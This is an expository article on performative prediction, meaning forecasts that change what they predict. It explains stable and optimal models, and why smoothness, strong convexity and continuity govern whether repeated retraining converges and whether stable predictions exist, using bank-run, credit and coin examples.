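# Why smoothness and randomization are needed for stable self-influencing predictions by AI

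## Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction is performative when publishing it, or deploying the model that makes it, changes the outcome it predicts. When a navigation app sends its users down an empty road, the road fills up. When a lender's model rates an applicant as risky, the lender charges more interest, and the higher payments make a default more likely. Statistics and machine learning mostly assumed that the predictor could not affect the source of its data. Without that assumption, a correct prediction may not exist, because every candidate prediction changes the outcome it has to match.

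Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers look at the number and decide whether to withdraw their money. Write p for the published probability and f(p) for the probability of a run once p is in print. In the example,

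f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the paper prints 30%, the chance of a run is 24.6%, so the forecast was too high. If it prints 70%, the chance is 71.8%, so the forecast was slightly too low. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are exactly right. Each is a fixed point of f, an input that the function returns unchanged. The choice among them matters to depositors, but better data on the bank will not help the AI make it, since all three are accurate.

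The cubic is made up, but people argue about the real curve. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that AI agents could speed up deposit runs, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). A month earlier, Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, cited technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as reasons not to expect such runs soon. This is partly a disagreement about how steep f is.

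### Stability and optimality

The general framework comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first appeared in 2020). Here, a model is a rule that turns a person's features, such as income and open credit lines, into a prediction. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters, θ. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on one example z, which consists of the features and the outcome. A common choice is squared error, the square of the difference between prediction and outcome. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the smallest average loss on a fixed distribution of examples.

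In the performative case, the data distribution depends on the model. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution that results when model θ is deployed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lender's map can capture both how interest rates set by the model change who defaults and how applicants change their payment habits to score better. The basic framework assumes that the distribution depends only on the currently deployed model, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution. The lender usually does not know the map and sees only the data that its own deployments generate.

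Now take two models, θ and φ, and write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of θ on the data that φ produces. Perdomo and colleagues call this the decoupled performative risk (papers differ on the order of the two arguments). When the two models are the same it becomes the performative risk, PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)), which is the loss the lender will actually suffer. There are then two ways for a model to count as best:

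| | Condition, for every rival θ |
|---|---|
| θ\* is performatively stable | Risk(θ\*, D(θ\*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ\*)) |
| θ\* is performatively optimal | Risk(θ\*, D(θ\*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) |

The left-hand sides are identical, but the right-hand sides use different data. Under stability, every rival model is evaluated on the data that θ\* produced, which stay fixed while the lender compares models, whereas under optimality each rival is evaluated on the data it would itself have produced. A lender with a stable model can collect a year of loans, refit, and get the same model back. Stable models are the fixed points of repeated risk minimization (RRM), the procedure of repeatedly deploying a model, collecting the resulting data, and fitting the best model to them for the next deployment.

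*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two conditions correspond to equilibria in game theory. A stable model is like a Nash equilibrium, in which the lender responds as well as possible to the population's current behavior. An optimal model is like a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the lender commits first and anticipates the population's reaction.

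Stability is also easier to check than optimality. The lender can test for stability by fitting the best model to its current data and seeing whether it beats the deployed one. Optimality is much harder to certify, because current data generally carry no information about how another model would perform on the data that deploying it would produce. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers because the data at a stable point provide no evidence against the model, even though a model with a smaller loss may exist.

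### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues separate the two ideas with a coin toss, which is small enough to work through by hand. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model predicts that the coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability is

1/2 + μX + LθX.

The term μX is the part of the bias that does not depend on the prediction, and L is the strength of the feedback. In this example, μ = 0.2 and L = 0.25. The loss is squared error, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0.

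When model φ is in use, the true probability for X = +1 is 1/2 + m, where m = μ + Lφ. The average squared error of any model θ on these data is 1/4 − 2mθ + θ², and by symmetry it is the same for X = −1. If m is held fixed, the error is smallest at θ = m. A stable model must minimize the error on the data that its own use produces, so θ = μ + Lθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − L) = 0.267.

To find the optimum, let m move with θ. Substituting m = μ + Lθ gives the performative risk,

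PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2L)θ²,

and the minimum is now at θ = μ/(1 − 2L) = 0.4. The table adds a third model, the one a statistician would fit to data from before any feedback, when the heads probability for X = +1 was 70%.

| Model | θ | Forecast for X = +1 | True probability once deployed | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before deployment | 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
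| Optimal | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model has the lowest loss even though its forecast is wrong by ten percentage points. Squared error is the sum of the coin's own unpredictability, which is q(1 − q) when the true probability is q, and the square of the forecast's error. The stable model has no forecast error, so its loss is the 0.179 from the coin it produces. The optimal model's exaggerated forecast adds 0.01 but makes the coin more lopsided. That coin lands heads 80% of the time and contributes only 0.16, for a total loss of 0.17.

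Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two routes to a low loss learning and steering. Learning means fitting the current data well, and steering means moving the data to where the loss is smaller. The coin example involves both. On the data that the stable model produces, switching to θ = 0.4 raises the loss from 0.179 to 0.197. But deploying θ = 0.4 changes the coin, and the loss falls by 0.027 to 0.170, which is lower than the stable model's loss. If the deployer then refits to the new data, the best model is θ = 0.3, with a loss of 0.16 on that data. Deploying that model shifts the coin back again, and further retraining leads away from the optimum at θ = 0.4 and down to the stable model at θ = 0.267.

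Whether the stable or the optimal model is preferable depends on what the forecast is for. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as the standard of honesty, calling a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes given that the forecast has been published. Of the two models, only the stable one is honest by that standard. When the forecast is a single probability scored by squared error, stability and honesty coincide, because announcing q minimizes the expected loss when the true probability is q. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting one's true belief is best so long as the report cannot affect the outcome. Someone using the forecast to make a decision will probably prefer a correct forecast of 76.7% to an incorrect one of 90%, regardless of which has the lower loss.

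### Three kinds of smoothness

Results in this field lean on four properties of functions.

A function is continuous if it has no jumps. A taxi fare based on exact distance is continuous in distance, while letter postage jumps at each weight limit. A Lipschitz function is continuous and also has a limit on its steepness, called the Lipschitz constant. On a road that is never steeper than 10%, a walker who covers 100 metres of horizontal distance can climb at most 10 metres. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The absolute error |y − θ| is convex in θ, and its graph is a V. A strongly convex function also curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed positive amount γ. The squared error (y − θ)² is strongly convex with γ = 2, but the absolute error is not strongly convex because the sides of the V are straight.

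Strong convexity prevents small changes in the data from causing large changes in the best model. Suppose outcomes are 0 or 1 and the share of 1s rises from 49% to 51%. The constant forecast that minimizes squared error, which is strongly convex, moves from 0.49 to 0.51, but the one that minimizes absolute error, which is not, jumps from 0 to 1.

"Smoothness" then turns up in three places, and it is easy to lose track of which one a given theorem is about.

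The loss is smooth if its slope with respect to θ changes at a rate of at most β as θ or the data point changes. For squared error, β = 2. Absolute error is not smooth, because its slope jumps from −1 to +1 where the error is zero.

The world's response can be smooth. Perdomo and colleagues measure this with the sensitivity L (they write ε), the most that D(θ) can move per unit change in θ. The movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least total work (probability mass times distance carried) needed to turn one distribution into the other. Raising θ by 0.1 in the coin example moves 0.025 of probability between heads and tails, so L = 0.25. When smoothness fails, the cause is usually a cutoff. Public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*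 (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites Wisconsin schools where the likelihood of graduation jumps at the cutoff.

Finally, the tests that an evaluator applies to forecasts can be smooth. The standard test is calibration, which requires rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Taken literally, the test puts 29.99% and 30.01% in separate bins. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, imagine 200 days at 30.01%, of which 10 were rainy, and 100 days at 29.99%, of which 80 were. This forecaster does badly on the literal test, even though it rained on 90 of the 300 days, exactly 30%. A small change in the forecasts can also ruin a perfect score. If it rains on half of all days, forecasting 50% every time gives zero calibration error, but changing each forecast by a different tiny amount puts every day in its own bin, where the forecast is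 off by about 50 percentage points. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, argue that a usable measure should not change much when a forecast moves from 60% to 59.999%.

Smooth calibration error fixes this. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) defines it as the largest total an evaluator can reach by assigning each forecast value a weight between −1 and 1, multiplying each day's miss (outcome minus forecast) by the weight for that day's forecast, and adding up the results. The weights must be a Lipschitz function of the forecast with constant 1, so nearby forecasts get similar weights, and misses at 29.99% and 30.01% can offset each other.

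The deployer picks the loss and the evaluator picks the tests, but neither has much control over how depositors or students react. An assumption about the response is therefore a claim about people and can be false. For retraining, the loss and the response together determine the feedback strength, ρ = Lβ/γ. Retraining converges if ρ is below 1, and for the coin it is 0.25.

### Existing, being findable, being good

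A stable prediction may not exist. For a single forecast, one is guaranteed to exist if f is continuous, by a fixed-point theorem that economists applied to this problem in the 1950s. Foster and Hart describe a simple counterexample for when f is not continuous, in which someone reads the forecast, makes the event happen if the forecast is below 50%, and prevents it otherwise. Any forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points.

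Even when a stable model exists, finding it can be computationally infeasible. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that computing an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard once ρ exceeds 1, even slightly if the required precision is fine enough. The problem is then at least as hard as computing Nash equilibria in general games, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The result holds even in a simple case, with squared error and a response that is linear up to a constant shift.

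A stable prediction may still be a poor one. If an event's probability equals whatever forecast is published, every forecast is a fixed point. Announcing 50% is honest and gives the event even odds, but the squared error is 0.25, the highest possible here, while announcing 0% or 100% brings the error to zero. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves more generally that a predictor can pass every bounded calibration test on the data it produces and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, with the highest performative risk of all.

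A model can also have low loss while the people it makes predictions about do badly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example based on realistic medical assumptions. A hospital that gave palliative radiotherapy to every end-stage cancer patient starts giving it only to those a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiation. They now do worse than before, which widens the gap in survival between the two groups, so the model ranks patients by risk at least as well as it did before deployment. In the paper's analysis of policies like this one, which restrict a treatment everyone previously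 received to patients with a good prognosis, a fall in the model's ranking performance would have been the sign that deployment had helped.

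## When repeated retraining settles down

Each round of repeated risk minimization (RRM) replaces the deployed model θ with G(θ), the model that best fits the data D(θ). A stable model is therefore a fixed point of G.

In the coin example, the best fit to the data collected after deploying model θ is G(θ) = 0.2 + 0.25θ. A deployer who starts with the pre-deployment model, θ = 0.2, gets 0.25 after one round, then 0.2625, then 0.2656. The stable model is θ ≈ 0.2667, and each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance to it.

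Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining behaves this way for a large class of problems. Suppose that the loss is γ-strongly convex and β-smooth, and that the distribution map has sensitivity L. Then for any two models θ and φ,

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ ρ ‖θ − φ‖, where ρ = Lβ/γ

and the double bars stand for the ordinary distance between two lists of parameters. If ρ is below 1, a round of retraining brings any two models closer together. It follows that there is exactly one stable model and that RRM converges to it from any starting point.

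### Why the distances shrink

*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a very short version of the proof. Suppose two lenders have identical customers, one deploys model θ and the other model φ, and both retrain. The proof bounds how far apart their new models can be.

Strong convexity limits how far each new model can move. The first lender's average loss is shaped like a bowl, with G(θ) at the bottom, where the gradient (the slope in every direction) is zero. Elsewhere, the size of the gradient is at least γ times the distance from G(θ). So if the gradient at some model is small, that model is close to G(θ).

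Sensitivity means the two lenders' datasets are at most L‖θ − φ‖ apart in earth mover's distance. Moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient by at most β, so the two lenders' gradients at any given model differ by at most βL‖θ − φ‖.

At G(φ), the second lender's gradient is zero, so the first lender's gradient has norm at most βL‖θ − φ‖. That norm is also at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖. Combining the two bounds and dividing by γ gives the inequality.

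This version of the argument assumes that the best fit is not at the edge of the allowed range, where the gradient need not be zero. The original proof covers the edges too. Both arguments require the gradient to change smoothly as the data point changes, but not as θ changes. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) states the theorem with this weaker condition.

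Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that repeated retraining converges to a single fixed point. The theorem applies to any map that multiplies all distances by at most a fixed factor ρ below 1. If the first round moves the model by one unit, all later rounds together can move it by at most ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …, which is finite, so the models converge to a limit, and that limit is a fixed point. There cannot be two fixed points, because retraining would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged.

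If φ is the stable model, the distance to it after t rounds of retraining is at most ρᵗ times the initial distance.

| ρ | Rounds that guarantee removing 99% of the distance |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 90 |

For a lender that needs a year of repayments before each refit, that is the difference between 7 years and 90. Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large social media platform might manage a few dozen deployments a year. At that rate, 90 rounds would take two or three years. A better proof could not guarantee faster convergence in general, because Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, constructed a problem on which RRM approaches the stable model no faster than ρᵗ, up to a constant.

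### Taking away one assumption at a time

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the theorem needs all of its assumptions, by giving a counterexample for each.

Repeated retraining can fail to settle if the loss is not strongly convex. Suppose the model is a single number θ between −1 and 1, deploying it produces the outcome y = Lθ, and the loss is βyθ, which is linear in θ, with L and β both positive. If the deployed model is φ, a new model θ has loss βLφθ. When φ is positive, this loss increases with θ, so retraining picks θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, so the loss now decreases with θ and retraining picks 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, from any starting point except 0 and however small L is.

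Yet the model 0, halfway between the two models that keep alternating, is stable. Deploying it produces y = 0, and every model then has a loss of zero, so none beats it. A deployer who sees retraining oscillate therefore can't conclude that no stable model exists.

The remedy is to add curvature to the loss. With an extra term (γ/2)θ², the best fit to data from φ becomes −ρφ, and at ρ = 0.5 retraining from 1 gives −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on toward 0. Perdomo and colleagues recommend adding a quadratic term like this, known as regularization, when the loss is convex but not strongly convex. In general the extra term also moves the stable model, although in this example the stable model stays at 0. Strong convexity mostly makes training faster on fixed data, but when the model influences its data, it can determine whether retraining converges at all.

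Next, smoothness. Keep y = Lθ, with L = 0.25, and use the loss

10γ · max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)²,

which is strongly convex but has a kink where yθ = −1. No finite β describes it. Deploying θ = 2 produces y = 0.5. The heavy first term then pushes the fit down until it reaches the kink, at θ = −2. Deploying −2 produces y = −0.5, and the fit runs back up to 2. There is a stable model here as well, at about 0.29, and retraining misses it every time.

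In the last counterexample, the loss is well-behaved but the feedback is too strong. With squared error and y = 1 + Lθ, the best fit is G(θ) = 1 + Lθ, so ρ = L. At L = 1, each round of retraining adds 1 to θ, and no stable model exists. At L = 2, the model θ = −1 is stable, but retraining from θ = 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15, moving further from −1 each round. Other methods can sometimes find a stable model when feedback is this strong, but the hardness result of Anagnostides and colleagues makes an efficient general method unlikely.

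### Smaller steps

Deploying a model moves the minimum it was fitted to, so fitting it all the way each round may be wasteful. Repeated gradient descent instead takes one step down the gradient on the current data, redeploys the model, and takes the next step on the new data. For the coin, with a step size of 0.1, each round removes 15% of the distance to the stable model, so removing 99% takes 29 rounds, compared with 4 for full retraining. The method saves computation but not deployments because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, every step still needs fresh data from the newly deployed model.

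The 2020 guarantee for repeated gradient descent required a stricter condition than the one for RRM: L < γ/(β + γ), even with tiny steps, rather than L < γ/β. When β = γ, this halves the amount of feedback the guarantee covers. Perdomo and colleagues asked whether the gap was real or an artifact of their analysis. Later proofs showed it was an artifact by covering the full range ρ < 1, and *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) removed a leftover assumption that the stable model lies in the interior of the range of allowed models.

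Small steps can succeed where full retraining fails. With the straight-line loss above, the gradient at θ is βLθ, which points away from 0, so small steps down the gradient lead to 0. The theorem does not cover this case, and whether the steps succeed depends on the direction in which the outcome responds to θ. If the outcome were y = −Lθ, small steps down the gradient would lead away from 0.

### Finite data

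So far we have assumed that the lender sees D(θ) exactly. A real lender sees a limited number of loans, so the model it fits to them is slightly off. Under stricter conditions, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining on such samples still gets within a distance δ of the stable model and, with high probability, stays there. The feedback strength must be below 1/2, and each round needs on the order of (1/(Lδ))ᵐ data points, where m is the number of dimensions of a data point. With ten features and one outcome, m is 11, so halving δ multiplies the required sample by 2¹¹, or 2,048.

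The need for such a large sample comes mainly from the method of proof. The proof requires a sample that resembles the whole distribution in earth mover's distance, which takes an enormous sample when the data has many dimensions. But the lender only needs the fitted model to be close to the one that unlimited data would give. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) splits the error after each round into the sampling error of the latest fit and the old error carried forward through G. Retraining shrinks the old error by a factor of ρ. If every fit is off by at most e, the total error settles at no more than e/(1 − ρ), a bound that Mahrous and Di Pietro also derive. The bound is 2e at ρ = 0.5 and 20e at ρ = 0.95.

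The deployer does not need to collect a batch of data before each update. "Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction" describes a "greedy" schedule, which updates and redeploys the model after every data point, and a "lazy" one, which makes many updates between deployments. Both converge to the stable model under conditions similar to those of the 2020 theorem.

### A simulated credit market

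Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated bank. They took 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, 45% of whom had defaulted, and treated them as the entire population, so there was no sampling error. The bank predicted default from ten features using logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Applicants could change three of these: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real estate loans they held.

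Each applicant weighs the benefit of a lower predicted risk against a cost that grows with the square of the change. The best choice is to shift each alterable feature by L times the weight that the bank's model puts on it, in the direction that lowers the predicted risk. The experimenters can therefore vary L to make applicants respond more or less strongly to the model. These shifts do not change an applicant's chance of defaulting, so in this simulation people only game the features.

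RRM converged within a few rounds when L was small and diverged when L was large. In a version with only two features, a small L led to a stable model close to the optimal one, while a large L made retraining oscillate. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most K per unit change in the data point, every stable model lies within 2KL/γ of every optimal one, so a small L keeps them close.

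The theory's conditions turned out to be much stricter than necessary. The bank's loss had γ of about 0.054 and β of at least 2, so the theorem guarantees convergence only for L below roughly 0.027. Of the values tested, only L = 0.01 qualified. The 2020 condition for repeated gradient descent did not hold at any setting, but the method still converged when L was small. This is consistent with the counterexamples, which show only that retraining fails to converge on some problems once ρ reaches 1. A lender that calculates a ρ above 1 has no guarantee of convergence, but retraining may still converge.

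Kehrenberg and colleagues note that most experiments in this field combine real records with an invented response, because borrowers may take years to change their finances and reapply. Such experiments can check the mathematics, but they can't show how strongly real borrowers respond, because the experimenter chooses that strength, L.

### Neural networks

The 2020 theorem requires a loss that is strongly convex in the model's parameters, which rules out neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this requirement by working with the model's predictions instead of its parameters. Applicants react to the risk scores a network gives them, and two networks with very different parameters can give the same scores. Squared error is strongly convex in a network's predictions, even though it is not convex in the network's parameters.

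Their theorem has the same form as the original. Distance is now the square root of the average squared difference between two models' predictions, and each round of retraining multiplies it by at most √(Cε)·M/γ. Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to predictions, M is the largest slope of the loss, and C limits how much deployment can distort the mix of applicants. If this factor is below 1 and the set of available prediction rules is convex (it includes every average of two of its members), retraining converges to a unique set of stable predictions. The prediction rules available to a network of fixed size do not form a convex set. For such networks, the theorem instead shows that retraining converges to a neighborhood of the stable predictions, provided that twice the factor is below 1. The neighborhood shrinks as the network gets better at approximating the ideal prediction rule.

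This result requires a stricter assumption about how people respond. Mofakhami and colleagues measure changes in the data by the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in how common each kind of applicant is. It is infinite if one model produces a kind of applicant that another model never does. The assumption therefore allows deployment to make some kinds of applicant rarer and others more common, but not to create new kinds. The response in the 2020 simulation generally breaks this rule because it shifts every point of a finite dataset by an amount that depends on the model. The restriction matters because, with earth mover's distance in place of the chi-squared divergence, Mofakhami and colleagues found a case where retraining alternates between two models forever, however small the sensitivity.

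The paper's own credit simulation uses an invented response that does obey the rule. The bank rejects each applicant with probability f + δ, where f is the predicted risk, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 − δ. A rejected applicant returns with new values for the alterable features, copied from another applicant at random. The contraction factor is then (1 − δ)/δ. The guarantee for networks requires twice this factor to be below 1, so δ must be above about 0.67. Retraining a small two-layer network converged at δ = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, as predicted.

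These are mild cases, however. At δ = 0.7 the bank turns away at least 70% of applicants whatever its model predicts, so any two models produce fairly similar data. The experiment shows that retraining can settle down even when the model is non-convex, but not that it can do so for neural networks under strong feedback.

### Reusing old data

RRM trains on only the latest round's data. Keeping some older data can help, especially when retraining overshoots. For example, with squared error and y = 1 − θ, ρ is 1 and retraining from 0 gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. If the deployer fits each new model to the last two rounds pooled together, the sequence is 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0.5625 and converges to the stable model at 0.5.

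Khorsandi and colleagues analyzed this kind of pooling in the prediction-based setting. They first removed the constant C from the contraction factor by measuring distances on the data the models produce. They then showed that pooling the last two rounds can raise the convergence threshold from 1 to about 1.155 if deployment barely distorts the mix of applicants.

Under the 2020 assumptions, no weighting of data from past rounds can guarantee a shrinkage factor below ρ/2 per round. At ρ = 0.95, a factor of 0.475 would remove 99% of the distance in 7 rounds instead of 90, but nobody has shown that pooling can achieve it. In the early rounds of a credit simulation with the same reject-and-resample response, pooling data from two rounds nearly halved the jump in loss after each deployment. Lengthening the window further helped less and less while taking more time and memory. Farina and Perdomo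 show that pooling all past data, then choosing at random among the resulting models, can give a looser kind of stability without any assumption about the response.

### When only some people respond

Many applicants never look at how a lender scores them. Lee and Zrnic model this by letting only a share 1 − α of the data respond to the deployed model. The whole distribution then shifts less, so its effective sensitivity is lower and the contraction factor falls from ρ to (1 − α)ρ. If ρ is 1.5 among those who respond, and they make up half of the applicants, the factor is 0.75 and retraining converges.

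But the data of people who don't respond to the model may change for other reasons, such as a recession, and then the stable model that retraining approaches moves too. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss, compared with deploying each round's stable model, is at most a constant times the initial distance to the stable model plus the total distance that the stable model moves. In their simulation, which used records of 30,000 credit card customers, a larger unresponsive share reduced the extra loss when that group's data stayed fixed and increased it when the data changed at random.

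When several lenders share a pool of applicants and all retrain at once, each lender's new model also changes the data that the others will fit next. Mahrous and Di Pietro put these influences in a table, with an entry for how far each lender's best fit can move per unit change in each lender's model. The table's spectral radius, the factor by which a disturbance grows per round in the long run, replaces ρ, and simultaneous retraining converges if it is below 1. Suppose four lenders form a ring where each model affects only the next lender's data, with strength c. An earlier condition, which combined all the influences into a single number, guaranteed convergence only for c below 0.5. The spectral condition guarantees it for any c below 1, because a disturbance shrinks by a factor of c each time it passes from one lender to the next.

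## Continuity and the existence of a stable prediction

Retraining is guaranteed to converge only when the feedback is weak, but a stable prediction can exist even when the feedback is much stronger. The proof for a single forecast takes a few lines.

Let f(p) be the probability of an event once forecast p is public, and suppose that f is continuous. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the difference f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. The difference is also continuous, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals 0 for some p between 0 and 1, inclusive. At that p, f(p) = p, so the forecast is correct once it is public.

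The proof works however steep f is. Suppose the probability falls in a straight line from 100% to 0% as the forecast rises from 45% to 55%. A forecast of 50% is then exactly right, even though retraining from any other starting forecast soon alternates between 0% and 100%.

The proof also provides a way to find a fixed point. In the bank example, a forecast of 0% is too low because it produces an 8.1% chance of a run, and a forecast of 50% is too high because it produces a 47.6% chance, so a fixed point must lie between them. The newspaper tries the midpoint, 25%, which is too high, then 12.5%, which is also too high, then 6.25%, which is too low, and closes in on 10%. Each trial halves the interval, so ten trials after the first two narrow it to less than 0.05 percentage points. The newspaper has to keep each forecast in print long enough to learn f(p), and because the search finds only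 one fixed point, the newspaper would not learn that 60% and 90% would also have been correct.

### Morgenstern's doubt and the 1954 answers

Perdomo traces the question to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public prediction can defeat itself. In 1954, Herbert Simon and the team of Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him with fixed-point theorems from topology.

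In a hypothetical election, some voters drift toward whichever candidate seems to be losing, so a candidate's share of the vote is 85% minus half the published forecast. If a pollster forecasts a tie, the candidate gets 60%. If the pollster publishes 60% instead, the candidate gets 55%, and correcting the forecast to 55% produces 57.5%. These are examples of Morgenstern's self-defeating forecast. A forecast of 56.7%, however, would be correct. Morgenstern was right that publishing one's best private guess can make it wrong, but at least one forecast will be correct if the vote share responds continuously to the forecast.

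The 1954 papers proved that such a forecast exists but gave no efficient way to find it. They also required only that the average forecast equal the average outcome, which is a weak standard when forecasts differ from person to person. A lender with two equally large groups of borrowers, whose default rates are 10% and 30%, meets that standard by forecasting 30% for the safer group and 10% for the riskier one.

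### Models with many parameters

With many parameters, a model is no longer simply too high or too low, and the proof needs a stronger theorem. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model exists under these conditions:

- The range of allowed parameters is convex and compact. Compact means that it is bounded and includes its own edges.
- The loss is convex in θ, and continuous in θ and the data point together.
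- The distribution map has some finite sensitivity L, however large.

The proof works with the set G(θ) of all models that fit the data D(θ) best. There can be several, because a loss that is convex but not strongly convex can have a flat bottom. Compactness and continuity ensure that there is at least one. By Berge's maximum theorem, they also ensure that if a sequence of deployed models approaches θ, and their best fits approach φ, then φ is a best fit to D(θ). Because the loss is convex, every model between two best fits is also a best fit. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to set-valued maps with these properties, and it gives a θ that belongs to its own G(θ).

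In the earlier example with loss βyθ and outcome y = Lθ, the best fit jumps from 1 to −1 as the deployed θ rises past 0. At θ = 0 every model has the same loss, so G(0) is the whole interval from −1 to 1. The graph of G is therefore a step with its vertical segment filled in, and the diagonal crosses that segment at 0, which is the stable model.

Subtracting θ² from that loss makes it curve downward, so it is no longer convex and the best fit is always at one end of the range. When the deployed model is 0, the models −1 and 1 tie for best, and every model between them fits worse. The graph of best fits therefore has a gap where it had a vertical segment, and the diagonal passes through the gap without meeting the graph. No stable model exists, although the response is as smooth as before.

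Like the contraction theorem, this one doesn't cover neural networks. For non-convex losses, Anagnostides and colleagues use a weaker condition, first-order stability, which requires only that the slope of the loss at the deployed model indicates no direction of improvement. This condition can be very weak: in the example just given, θ = 0 satisfies it because the slope there is zero, even though θ = 0 has the highest loss of any model on the data it produces.

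Without compactness, a stable model may not exist, because retraining can increase θ without limit, as in the earlier example with squared error and y = 1 + θ. If the deployer limits θ to values between −10 and 10, retraining stops at 10. The outcome is then 11, and no allowed model fits it better than 10 does. A stable model therefore exists, consistent with the theorem, but its prediction is always too low by 1. Stability guarantees that the prediction matches the average outcome only if the allowed range includes that average. A single probability scored by squared error always meets this condition, because the average of 0s and 1s lies between 0 and 1.

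The range of models must not have gaps either. Suppose f(p) = 1 − p, and the forecaster may announce only 0% or 100%. The only stable forecast is 50%, which isn't allowed, and announcing either 0% or 100% makes the other one correct.

### When the response jumps

Continuity of the response is the condition most likely to fail in practice. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which all the other conditions hold, similar to Foster and Hart's reader who defeats every forecast. In one version, the forecast θ can be any number from 0 to 1, the loss is squared error, and the outcome is 1 if θ is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who deploys 0 observes a 1 and retrains to 1, then observes a 0 and retrains to 0, and so on. No forecast is stable, because the outcome minus the forecast jumps from 1/2 to −1/2 at the cutoff without passing through zero.

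Every forecast is off by at least 1/2, so none is close to stable. An optimal forecast still exists at θ = 1/2, where the loss is 1/4, the lowest possible, even though this forecast gives a 50% chance to an event that is then certain to happen. Stable mixtures exist if the forecaster may randomize between models on either side of the cutoff.

This example has no correct forecast because the jump goes down. Suppose instead that the chance of a bank run is 5% when the forecast is below 40%, and 90% when it is 40% or more. Then 5% and 90% are both correct forecasts. In general, if raising the forecast never lowers the probability, a fixed point exists however many jumps f has. To see why, take all forecasts p with f(p) ≥ p, and let p\* be the smallest number that none of them exceeds. Each such p satisfies p ≤ f(p) ≤ f(p\*), so p\* ≤ f(p\*). Applying f to both sides shows that f(p\*) is also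 one of these forecasts, so f(p\*) ≤ p\*. Therefore f(p\*) = p\*.

This is a simple case of Tarski's fixed-point theorem, which also covers many forecasts at once, provided that raising any of them never lowers any of the probabilities. Self-fulfilling predictions of this kind always have a consistent value. Finding it can still be hard when there are many forecasts: *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) states its result in its title. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which is the usual standard for calling it efficient.)

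### When there is no optimum

A jump can also remove the optimal model. Suppose a company posts a guard at every site where the predicted risk of burglary, θ, is above zero. Guards always deter burglars, and burglars always rob an unguarded site. The outcome is then 1 at θ = 0 and 0 for every θ above 0, so the squared error is 1 at θ = 0 and θ² everywhere else. Lowering the forecast from 1% to 0.1% reduces the error from 0.0001 to 0.000001, and the company can improve any positive forecast by choosing a smaller positive one. The error approaches 0 but never reaches it, so no forecast is optimal.

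In a footnote to their 2020 paper, Perdomo and colleagues say that optimal models always exist if θ may take infinite values. Allowing infinite values helps when the risk keeps falling as θ grows without bound, but it doesn't help here, because the problem occurs at θ = 0. The claim needs an extra condition, such as that the performative risk is continuous on a compact range, which guarantees that it attains its minimum. When the loss is bounded, the conditions for a stable model to exist already ensure that this extra condition holds.

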